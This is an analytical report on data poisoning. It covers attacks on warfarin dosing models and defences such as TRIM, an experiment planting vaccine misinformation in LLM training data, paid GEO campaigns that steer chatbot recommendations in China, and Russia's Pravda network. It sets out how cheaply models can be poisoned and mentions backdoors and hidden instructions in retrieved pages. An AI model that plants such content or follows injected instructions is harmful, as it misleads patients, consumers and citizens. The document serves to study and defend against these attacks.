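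The median dose before the poisoning was 30 milligrams a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 milligrams. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so any larger change is an overdose, unless the model recommended a meaningless negative amount. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients' doses still changed by about 75% or more. That rate required only about 40 false records, because the training set held about 470 honest ones.

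The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the learning method, but knowing the data mattered little. When the researchers designed the false records using a substitute set of patients instead of the real training set, the poisoned model's error on the warfarin data was 9% higher with LASSO and 30% higher with ridge.

The dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so about 12 of them would have had to conspire to falsify 20%. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, therefore tried falsifying 2%, roughly one contributor's share. They assumed the attacker did not know what kind of model the data would train. They counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the patient's true therapeutic dose. Across seven kinds of model, the number of patients with an acceptable dose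 fell by a median of 21%.

### What the defences restored

Jagielski and colleagues also built a defence, TRIM. It fits a model to part of the data, keeps the records that this model predicts best, refits the model to those, and repeats. With TRIM, the error of the ridge and LASSO models stayed within 1% of the error without poisoning. The researchers reported this result as model error and did not convert it to doses.

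TRIM requires the user to specify how many records to discard. Discarding too few leaves some poison in the data, while discarding too many removes genuine patients' records. Müller and colleagues object that the 2018 tests supplied the true share of poison, which a hospital would not know. Their own version, iTrim, tries several shares and picks the point after which discarding more records no longer sharply reduces the training error. In the 2% test, it restored the number of acceptable doses to about its original level.

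A method that discards badly predicted records may also discard patients with rare genes, whose correct doses look like errors. Other methods, such as Huber regression, keep outliers but give them less weight. Müller and colleagues' attack barely affected Huber regression. But when Jagielski and colleagues tried it against their own attack on house-price data, it did worse than no defence, because their false records resembled real ones.

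### Vaccine misinformation in a language model

Language models give advice in sentences, so the damage is harder to measure than a change in milligrams. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published an experiment on this in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US patient-safety agency, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a public collection of web text and medical sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

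The researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, documents that mention these topics make up about 4.5% of the Pile. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false articles, then replaced between 0.5% and 1% of the relevant text with them, in one field at a time. Models trained on the altered data repeated more misinformation about the chosen topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

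The researchers then replaced a smaller share of the training data, one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%), with misinformation about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. Tangermann quotes this result, their best known, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost five dollars to generate.

The statistical evidence for that last result is modest. Carew, a physician who appraised the study for other doctors, gives the P value as 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference that large would turn up in about one in 26 experiments. Carew's main criticism is that the researchers used only one training dataset. The five dollars covers only writing the articles, not getting them through collection and filtering.

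The researchers altered copies of the Pile and trained models on those copies. For Meta's LLaMA 2, they only estimated that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. Some accounts overstate which models they poisoned. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, describes them as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

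### A share or a number of articles?

The LLaMA 2 estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, so 20 times as many tokens require 20 times as many articles. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of the size of the dataset. If the same is true here, 2,000 articles might be enough for LLaMA 2 as well. But the finding may not apply to vaccine misinformation, which has no trigger and competes with much accurate text on the same subject.

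*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared false medical claims in public training data with the claims that models trained on it repeat. Nobody had planted these claims to influence a model. Models were more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of the documents about it supported it, and this share was a better predictor than the number of supporting documents. Something else about the widely supported claims may explain part of this correlation. Some documents disputed even well-established facts. In one collection, Dolma, 17% of the relevant documents went against the statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, and many of these described personal experiences.

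In most of Müller and colleagues' dose-prediction models, error grew steadily with the poisoned share of the training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) therefore overgeneralize in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* when they conclude, from a review of 41 studies, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system whatever the size of its training data. Their conclusion may hold for backdoors in image classifiers and language models.

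### Why medical tests missed the change

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks used. Such benchmarks resemble multiple-choice medical exams, and a model that can pick the right answer from a list may still write something harmful when a patient asks an open question.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model supports a false medical claim. *Diagnosing our datasets* reports that every model tested denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines. But when the researchers asked how vaccines contain microchips, two older models, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations. Across questions that assumed a false claim, 54% of the answers denied the claim and 31% supported it. A test with only neutral questions would miss this effect.

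Later studies also found that standard tests can miss poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in October 2025, used poisoned examples to fine-tune models for advice on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost the same on medical benchmarks as it had before. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one model on a false fact about the spleen and another on the true version. On a general test of 14,042 questions, the poisoned model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other. Both scored about eight points below the original model, so a tester who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have blamed the poison for a drop caused by the extra training.

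### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with more careful prompts and further training on instructions, but neither worked. Checking the models' answers worked better. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claimed relationship between them against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "this drug treats that disease". It flags claims that the graph does not support.

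The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also gives its F1 score, 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content it caught (recall, R) with the share of its alarms that were right (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The review reports a precision of 81.3%, but its F1 of 0.857 and recall of 0.919 imply about 80%. Either way, about one alarm in five was false.

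In a hospital, the proportion of false alarms could be much higher than in the test, because most answers would be harmless. If half the test items were harmful, the program must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if a hospital's assistant gave 10,000 answers and 100 were harmful, the program would catch 92 of those and wrongly flag about 2,200 others. Only 4% of its alarms would be right, and busy doctors might soon ignore them. Whatever the proportion of harmful items in the test, the share of correct alarms would fall if harmful answers were rarer in use.

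A graph can also be out of date or contain false records. TechSpot notes that even PubMed includes treatments that better evidence has since replaced. A check built on old literature might flag correct new advice as wrong.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that states a false fact does not always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. They then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital. A fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities, and it could correct one wrong answer. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements.

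The models also made other mistakes, so that result is less reassuring than it sounds. Google's Gemma 2 chose the right capital 88.1% of the time after training on the true fact and 61.7% after training on the false one. Choosing the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. Some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and some the false one, and together they could point to a third city. Training the models on the correct fact afterwards restored their direct answers but not their decisions.

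Nobody has run this experiment with medical decisions. But a treatment choice also draws on several facts, such as a patient's kidney function, age and other medicines. If the same thing happened with these choices, a poisoned model might recommend a drug that appears nowhere in the poisoned text, and investigators who searched the training data for that drug would find nothing wrong.

### An invented disease

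One test using false medical data has reached public chatbots. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before other scientists review it. The papers thanked a colleague on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

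By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some users received such answers after asking only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, without naming the condition. The timing suggests that the services retrieved the information, as with the hot-dog page, but the test did not rule out that it came from their training data.

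Human readers also failed to notice that the disease was invented. Three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

### Harm to patients, and what might prevent it

Nobody has documented a patient harmed by deliberately poisoned training data. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, found little direct evidence of what happens to people who receive wrong AI advice, whatever the cause of the error. Most studies grade the answers but do not follow patients to see whether they delayed treatment, took the wrong medicine or died, so harm may have occurred without anyone recording it.

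Other publications blur this distinction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, also from October 2026, says the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", but its evidence for this is Alber and colleagues' laboratory result. Abtahi and colleagues are more careful. They describe eight possible attacks, including one on the allocation of donor organs, and label them all as projections. They rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three.

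For warfarin, the usual safeguards would probably catch many of the largest errors. Doctors monitor patients with a blood test, the INR, which measures how long blood takes to clot and should be between 2 and 3 for most of them. Prescribing software or a pharmacist may also flag a high dose. If the software blocked any dose above 70 milligrams a week, it would stop the increase from 30 to 72 milligrams. But a patient who needs only 15.5 milligrams, as about a tenth do, would go up to 37 with the same percentage increase. The software would allow that dose because it is ordinary for other people, and the patient would depend on a blood test to catch the error before serious bleeding began.

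Prescription safeguards can't catch bad advice that doesn't result in a prescription. If a chatbot persuades a parent to refuse a vaccine, for example, there is no order for a pharmacist to question. According to the October review on misinformation, the potential for harm is greatest when people use AI to diagnose themselves or choose medicines without a health professional.

Retrieval could help by giving the model a current treatment guideline to answer from, but it did little to correct Alber and colleagues' poisoned models. Retrieval also exposes the model to new attacks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that a web page or clinical note may contain hidden instructions that change what the model does. It considers this risk often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that look up documents.

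A doctor who knows the subject may reject an absurd recommendation, but slightly worse advice for one group of patients is much harder to notice. Each case looks like normal variation, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many patients. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take six to twelve months to detect such an attack, and longer where privacy rules limit how institutions can compare records.

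## The economic damage

An organisation that uses a poisoned model can create four kinds of cost. Some of its decisions will be wrong, and the organisation or someone else bears the losses. It may have to check past decisions to find the wrong ones. It has to clean the data and retrain the model. People may also start to avoid the service, so the organisation loses part of the benefit it paid for and has to serve them in more expensive ways, such as by telephone.

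### When doubt costs more than error

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agency uses a model to decide 1 million benefit claims, and poisoned data makes 0.2% of the decisions wrong. Each wrong decision costs 1,500 dollars, so the total loss is

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 1,500 = 3 million dollars

The agency then discovers the poisoning but cannot tell which 2,000 claims it affected. Rechecking one claim costs 10 dollars in staff time, so rechecking all of them costs

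1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million dollars

Finding the errors therefore costs more than three times as much as the errors themselves. Rechecking everything is the cheaper choice only if

cost of one check < share of decisions that are wrong × loss per wrong decision

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.002 × 1,500 = 3 dollars. Checking becomes worth the money if a check costs less than 3 dollars, if more than about 0.67% of the decisions are wrong, or if each wrong decision costs more than 5,000 dollars. It also becomes worth the money if the agency can narrow the search to fewer than 300,000 claims. If its records show that only 100,000 claims depended on the poisoned data, it can spend 1 million dollars to correct 3 million dollars' worth of errors.

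Rechecking a random sample is much cheaper. A sample of 10,000 claims would cost 100,000 dollars to recheck and would turn up about 20 wrong decisions. That is enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, but it leaves about 1,980 affected people unidentified.

Suppose that cleaning the data and retraining the model costs another 400,000 dollars, and that 5% of the next million claimants avoid the online service and telephone instead. At an extra 15 dollars each, those calls add 750,000 dollars. The total cost to the agency is then 4.15 million dollars if it leaves the errors alone and 11.15 million if it finds and corrects them all.

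Those totals combine losses to different people. If the model rejected valid claims, the claimants lost the 3 million dollars and the agency saved it, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would have no reason to search. If the model approved invalid claims, the agency lost the money and the recipients gained it. The 10 million dollars of staff time is lost in either case.

### Paying for a chatbot's recommendation

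The clearest commercial case comes from China, where the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026 exposed companies that take money to make AI services recommend products. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, reported that these companies publish large volumes of promotional articles to influence chatbots' answers. They call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after search engine optimisation, the older business of raising a website's search ranking. GEO can be honest, as when a company publishes accurate information in a form that AI services find easily, but the companies in the programme made things up.

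For a broadcaster's reporters, an industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". Software sold openly online produced more than a dozen articles about it, and within hours two mainstream AI models were recommending it (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, *China Daily*).

A three-month subscription to a GEO service cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about 520 to 4,765 dollars) on large shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com, according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media. One provider, which guaranteed a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations, told the broadcaster it had served more than 200 clients in a year.

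No customer lost money on the wristband, because it did not exist, but real products have benefited too. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes a little-known liquor brand that placed articles on small websites claiming it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several AI services then listed it among the country's top ten liquors. The newspaper also mentions fake reviews that influenced people buying coffee machines, and invented experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals.

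Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-culture industry association, told the newspaper that many buyers of GEO services are small or new brands. Sellers of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because their profit margins are high and product standards are less developed. This fits a theoretical model described by CUHK Business School in Hong Kong. In the model, companies with good products can rely on genuine reviews but those with poor products have to fake them, and the AI service treats both kinds as evidence. Customers may then pay for a worse product than they would otherwise have chosen, and honest competitors lose the sale.

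The companies that pay for GEO may be wasting their money as well. According to Wang, a provider asks a chatbot about a type of product before and after the campaign, and counts the job as basically done if the client's brand was missing at first and appears later. But chatbots vary their answers. Suppose that one already names the brand in 30% of its answers. Even if the campaign has no effect, the chance that the brand is missing from one answer and present in the next is

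0.7 × 0.3 = 21%

If the brand has a 30% chance of appearing in each answer and the provider asks five times after the campaign, the chance that the brand appears at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A client who sees only the successful answer cannot tell whether the campaign worked.

### Search results, not training

The trade seems to have worked through retrieval. The chatbots recommended the wristband within hours, too soon for training to be the cause, as with the hot-dog page. *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司*, an investigation by 陈, 杨 and 王 for the newspaper Global Times, reports that some sellers describe the service the same way, promising priority in the results chatbots find by searching online.

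The chatbots also stopped recommending the wristband much sooner than retraining would have allowed. Some users were still getting recommendations for it a day after the broadcast, but most chatbots soon stated that it was not a real product, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

Chinese officials and newspapers nevertheless call the practice data poisoning, and the label has caused confusion abroad. *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the sellers as poisoning training data. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told 北京青年报 that people should first ask whether a problem arose while the model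 was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer.

The distinction also helps make sense of the AI companies' replies. According to Cheng, ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if a service built on Qwen had recommended the wristband, because the service could have taken the claim from search results.

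Lian expects the two routes to merge. Later models may train on the planted articles, and other AI systems may rewrite and republish them, until many sources appear to agree even though they all copied the same claim. If this projection is right, the trade's effects would last much longer.

### Fines smaller than the fees

When the programme aired, China had no regulations specific to GEO. On 30 April, its internet regulator began a four-month campaign against AI misuse, which included checks on the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the campaign's new targets.

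Local regulators used existing law against individual companies. *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026), a report on the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), describes two fines of 50,000 yuan (about 7,200 dollars) each. In June, the regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district announced a fine against a GEO provider that had made up a rating of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99% for itself. In October, Shenzhen's regulator announced a fine against a small provider that had tested AI models to learn what they would cite, then published made-up industry ratings on several social platforms.

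At the advertised prices, a provider would earn 50,000 yuan from fourteen of the cheapest subscriptions or fewer than two of the most expensive. A provider with 200 clients could probably treat that amount as a business expense.

The fines are also a poor measure of how much harm the trade did. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law researchers at Nankai University, explain that a regulator can punish false advertising without proving that an AI service cited it or that any customer believed it. A regulator that accuses a provider of disrupting an AI service has to prove more. They argue that a wrong citation is not by itself a disruption in the legal sense, and that one chatbot answer is too little evidence because answers vary. They recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the provider published and when.

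By October, China also had voluntary standards for the industry. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that they cover contracts, pricing, manipulation and ways of measuring a brand's visibility in AI answers.

The trade continued despite the fines and the standards. In *AI给你的标准答案，可能是商家花钱买来的*, an undercover investigation published on China Youth Daily's website in November, 王, 黄 and colleagues (2026) found some providers willing to promote health products without seeing the client's licences. Some promised that there was no legal risk. Others offered to raise the ranking of individual doctors and lawyers, where a bad choice can harm a customer much more than buying a bad coffee machine.

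### Investors, banks and lenders

Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, warned in August that rigged AI answers could also mislead investors, and used the wristband to explain the method. Investors who ask a chatbot about a small company are probably more exposed than those who ask about a large bank. Few people write about small companies, and a specialist quoted by The Star considers manipulation easiest on "niche topics where AI has very little data to work with". Hypothetically, a shareholder in such a company could plant praise for it and sell when the price rose, but the wristband demonstration did not test this.

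Fraud-detection and credit-scoring models are exposed through a different source, the records of past customers that banks use to train them. If criminals could get enough fraudulent payments recorded as honest, the next version of a fraud detector might let similar payments through. False repayment records could lead a credit-scoring model to approve people who will not repay, or to refuse people who would. Both cases are also hypothetical, and the closest documented incidents are the campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal.

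Losses from poisoning are easy to confuse with losses from other AI-related fraud. For example, the attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks did not involve training data, so a total for "AI fraud" that included them would not measure the cost of poisoning. Losses that poisoning does cause are just as likely to be attributed to something else. A bank with a poisoned fraud detector would see only more fraud, and a lender with a poisoned credit model would see only more unpaid loans, so either might blame ordinary crime or a weak economy.

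### What the published figures measure

The largest published sums are for all spending on GEO, honest and dishonest. 易观分析's *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), a report by the market research company Analysys, put the Chinese market at 250 million yuan in 2025 and forecast 3 billion for 2026 and 9 billion for 2027. In September, 第一财经日报's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026), a social media post by the business newspaper Yicai, described a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan, about 33 times the Analysys forecast for 2026.

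Even an accurate market figure would not measure the damage. A provider might charge 3,600 yuan for a campaign that fails and misleads no customers. If the same campaign persuaded 1,000 people to overpay by 50 yuan each for a blood-pressure monitor, they would lose 50,000 yuan in total, almost 14 times the fee.

Other widely quoted numbers show how little an attack may require, but they don't measure what the victims would lose. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a feature for the technology site IT Pro, cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor as a warning to businesses. Another such number is the 60 dollars a year that could have bought control of part of an image dataset.

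Counts of incidents are no more reliable. The OECD's monitor has at least two other entries that overlap with the one on GEO, so adding up the entries could count one trade three times. *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) covers the same trade as part of a wider crackdown. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* describes an exposed "industry chain" that plants false data and backdoors in AI models, and lists misleading product recommendations among its harms. It classifies the harm as partly economic but gives no amount. An AI system wrote the summaries and the reasons for classifying each case as an incident, and the OECD asks readers not to report them as its official views.

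None of these figures is a reliable count of poisoning incidents or total of the losses, and better bookkeeping alone would not produce one, because an organisation that never discovers the poisoning reports nothing. If the benefits agency in the example never discovered it, the wrong decisions would still cost 3 million dollars, but the recorded cost would be zero. If the agency did discover it and rechecked every claim, most of the recorded cost would be the 10 million dollars spent on checking. Reported losses therefore depend heavily on who looks for poisoning and how thoroughly they respond. Manipulated chatbot answers are particularly easy to miss because, as Lian points out, an answer that is wrong today may be right tomorrow, and each planted article may look like ordinary advertising.

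Commercial interests push estimates upwards. A security company sells more protection if customers expect large losses, and a GEO provider wins more clients if its methods seem powerful and its market seems to be growing. The Beijing provider invented its market share and renewal rate, and a careless analyst could easily have copied those figures into a market report.

There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Suppose that the true losses are 100 million dollars and that vendors quadruple whatever victims report. If victims discover 5% of the losses, the published figure will be 20 million dollars. If they discover half, it will be 200 million. Nobody has measured what share of losses victims discover or how much vendors exaggerate.

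## The political damage

To spread a false story abroad through ordinary propaganda, a government must get people to open a page or watch a video, and they may notice who published it. Hershkovitz explains that poisoning works without this contact. The planted page only has to reach an AI system, and people later read its claim in a chatbot's answer or an analyst's summary. The page can be dull, badly translated and almost unread. Someone who would never trust a Russian state broadcaster may accept its claim from a chatbot that doesn't mention the source.

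### A news network with few readers

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed 193 such sites in February 2024, according to Riddle, an online publication about Russia. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a network of about 150 domains a year later. About 70 were aimed at Europe and about 40 at Ukrainian cities and regions. The sites copy from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

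The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output. NewsGuard quotes its average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, which comes to

20,273 × 182.5 ≈ 3.7 million articles a year

The usual figure is 3.6 million articles. Both figures are projections from a sample that left out some of the most active sites, so the real output may be higher. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited only 92 different articles, so the audit could not support NewsGuard's claim that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

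Hardly anyone reads these sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state channel RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The small audience is the main evidence that the network writes for machines. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. But NewsGuard connects Dougan to the network only through false stories that the network republished, so his remark doesn't show what its operator plans.

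*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that the network also gives crawlers a directory of its pages. Ordinary news sites do the same to appear in search results. The network started in April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably not created to influence chatbots, though that may have become a purpose later. The high output could also be meant to impress whoever pays for it. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape AI answers, but the evidence is circumstantial.

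Hershkovitz reports that the network's material has also entered several language editions of Wikipedia. A Wikipedia citation can lead a chatbot's search to a Pravda page or make the page seem more credible. A model trained on Wikipedia's text is affected less by the link than by the sentence it supports, because training on an article does not mean training on the pages it cites.

### Why the audits disagree

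NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims in March 2025. It asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then with a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate the following month, using five of NewsGuard's claims and eight questions of their own.

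Other audits measured different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, counted citations of sources attributed to the Russian state. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, counted citations of any state-aligned outlet. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) summarises the largest audit, which appeared in December.

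| Audit | Published | Questions | Systems | Counted answers that | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 15 claims, each asked three ways | 10 | repeated the false claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | October 2025 | 13, in English | 4 | confirmed the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 300, in five languages | 4 | cited Russian state-attributed sources | almost 20% |
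| FDD | March 2026 | about 180 | 3 | cited any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Demos | July 2026 | 3,000 answers | 5 | supported or amplified the claim | about 17% |
| NPR | August 2026 | 30, in English | 6 | failed to debunk the claim clearly | about 25% |
| GDI | October 2026 | 128 answers per model | 2 | repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | December 2026 | 6,000 | 5 | agreed with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

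Much of the spread comes from definitions. FDD's 57% includes citations of Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and every question ended with an instruction to cite sources. GDI's results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 give three different rates, depending on what is counted. The model repeated the claim in 70% of its answers. It flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those, which leaves 28% of all answers with no specific warning. It presented the claim as true in about 20%.

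The results of the two audits from spring 2025 were also closer than their headlines suggest. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, linked to false stories on Pravda sites. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 of 416 answers, or 8%, cited the network, and only four of those used it to support a false claim. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a cautionary note, and a third of its prompts were designed to elicit falsehoods.

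Both relied on very few claims. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each question, and 21 answers in total supported a falsehood. Replacing one question that produced no such answers with one that always did would have raised the rate from 5% to about 13%.

Greene and Shapiro's audit is much less exposed to this problem. Their software generated questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they came from news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. These figures are the best available estimate of what a typical user asking about the war would see, but they are of little use for judging answers on obscure subjects.

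The answers may also have improved. Chatbots debunked 48% of the claims in NewsGuard's 2025 audit and about three quarters in the 2026 test with NPR. But the later test used different claims and left out the malicious prompts, so part of the gain reflects easier questions. NPR also found that the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

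An audit done only in English can miss differences between languages. Euronews (2026) reports that when the research group Policy Genome tested six chatbots, the language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked four related open models about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. They found that the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the form of the question mattered more than which country's users a model was built for.

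### Too few sources, or too many planted ones?

Alyukov and colleagues propose an alternative to the theory that Russia has trained chatbots to repeat its claims, a tactic the American Sunlight Project calls "LLM grooming". They suggest that chatbots repeat these claims because of what researchers call data voids, topics on which reliable publications have written little or nothing. When a chatbot searches for an answer on such a topic, it uses whatever it finds.

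Their citations fit this account. Three questions concerned well-known claims that journalists had already debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Five questions contained obscure details copied from Pravda stories, and 20 of 160 answers (12.5%) cited the network. For the five NewsGuard claims, 14 of 160 answers (about 9%) did. The Insider, an investigative news site, reported that the ISD audit also found large differences by topic. Chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5% of answers about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of those about war crimes or refugees.

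The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns the network's purpose and the other the conditions in which it succeeds. Suppose that a service picks five pages at random from all those that discuss a claim. If 20 pages repeat the claim and 20 correct it, the chance that all five repeat it is

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 2.4%

If the network publishes 200 pages instead of 20, the chance rises to about 62%. If nobody has published a correction, the chance is 100%, however few pages the network plants. Real search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random, but the example shows how flooding and scarcity can work together. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools were less accurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

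Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But Pravda publishes about 10,000 articles a day, so it will cover obscure subjects without targeting them. An attacker can also create a void by inventing an event. GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, eight times about Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russia had falsely claimed to have captured. Reliable outlets had not covered the capture because it had not happened. The model gave four different kinds of answer, ranging from saying there was no evidence of a capture to stating flatly that Russia controlled the town.

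Researchers could separate the effect of scarce sources from that of flooding. They could publish an accurate article on a neglected topic and ask the chatbots again. If the false answers stopped, the lack of sources would have been the main weakness. They could also compare equally neglected topics on which the network had published different numbers of pages. If false answers were more common on topics with more of these pages, flooding would have an effect of its own. GDI tried a third approach and blocked 191 known sites from Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result is consistent with other pages carrying the same claims.

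### Retrieved answers and trained ones

Most of these audits can't show whether a false answer came from a search or from training. All six chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, and Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search. A link to a Pravda article suggests the answer came from a search, and so does a subject as recent as the supposed capture of Volnoye, but an unsourced answer about an older claim could have come from either.

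DFRLab found 37 English-language articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. Deduplication might remove many of them, because the network copies other sites' text.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model. That finding may not hold for claims about the war, which, unlike a backdoor, have no trigger. The idea that 40,000 articles will change future answers is a projection.

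DFRLab looked for direct traces of propaganda in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the openings of known articles and checking whether it continued them word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, too early to include most Pravda articles. It reproduced almost all of an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It could not reproduce articles from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages, so being archived was not enough to make an article reproducible. A model that can reproduce an article also does not necessarily present its claims as true when answering a question.

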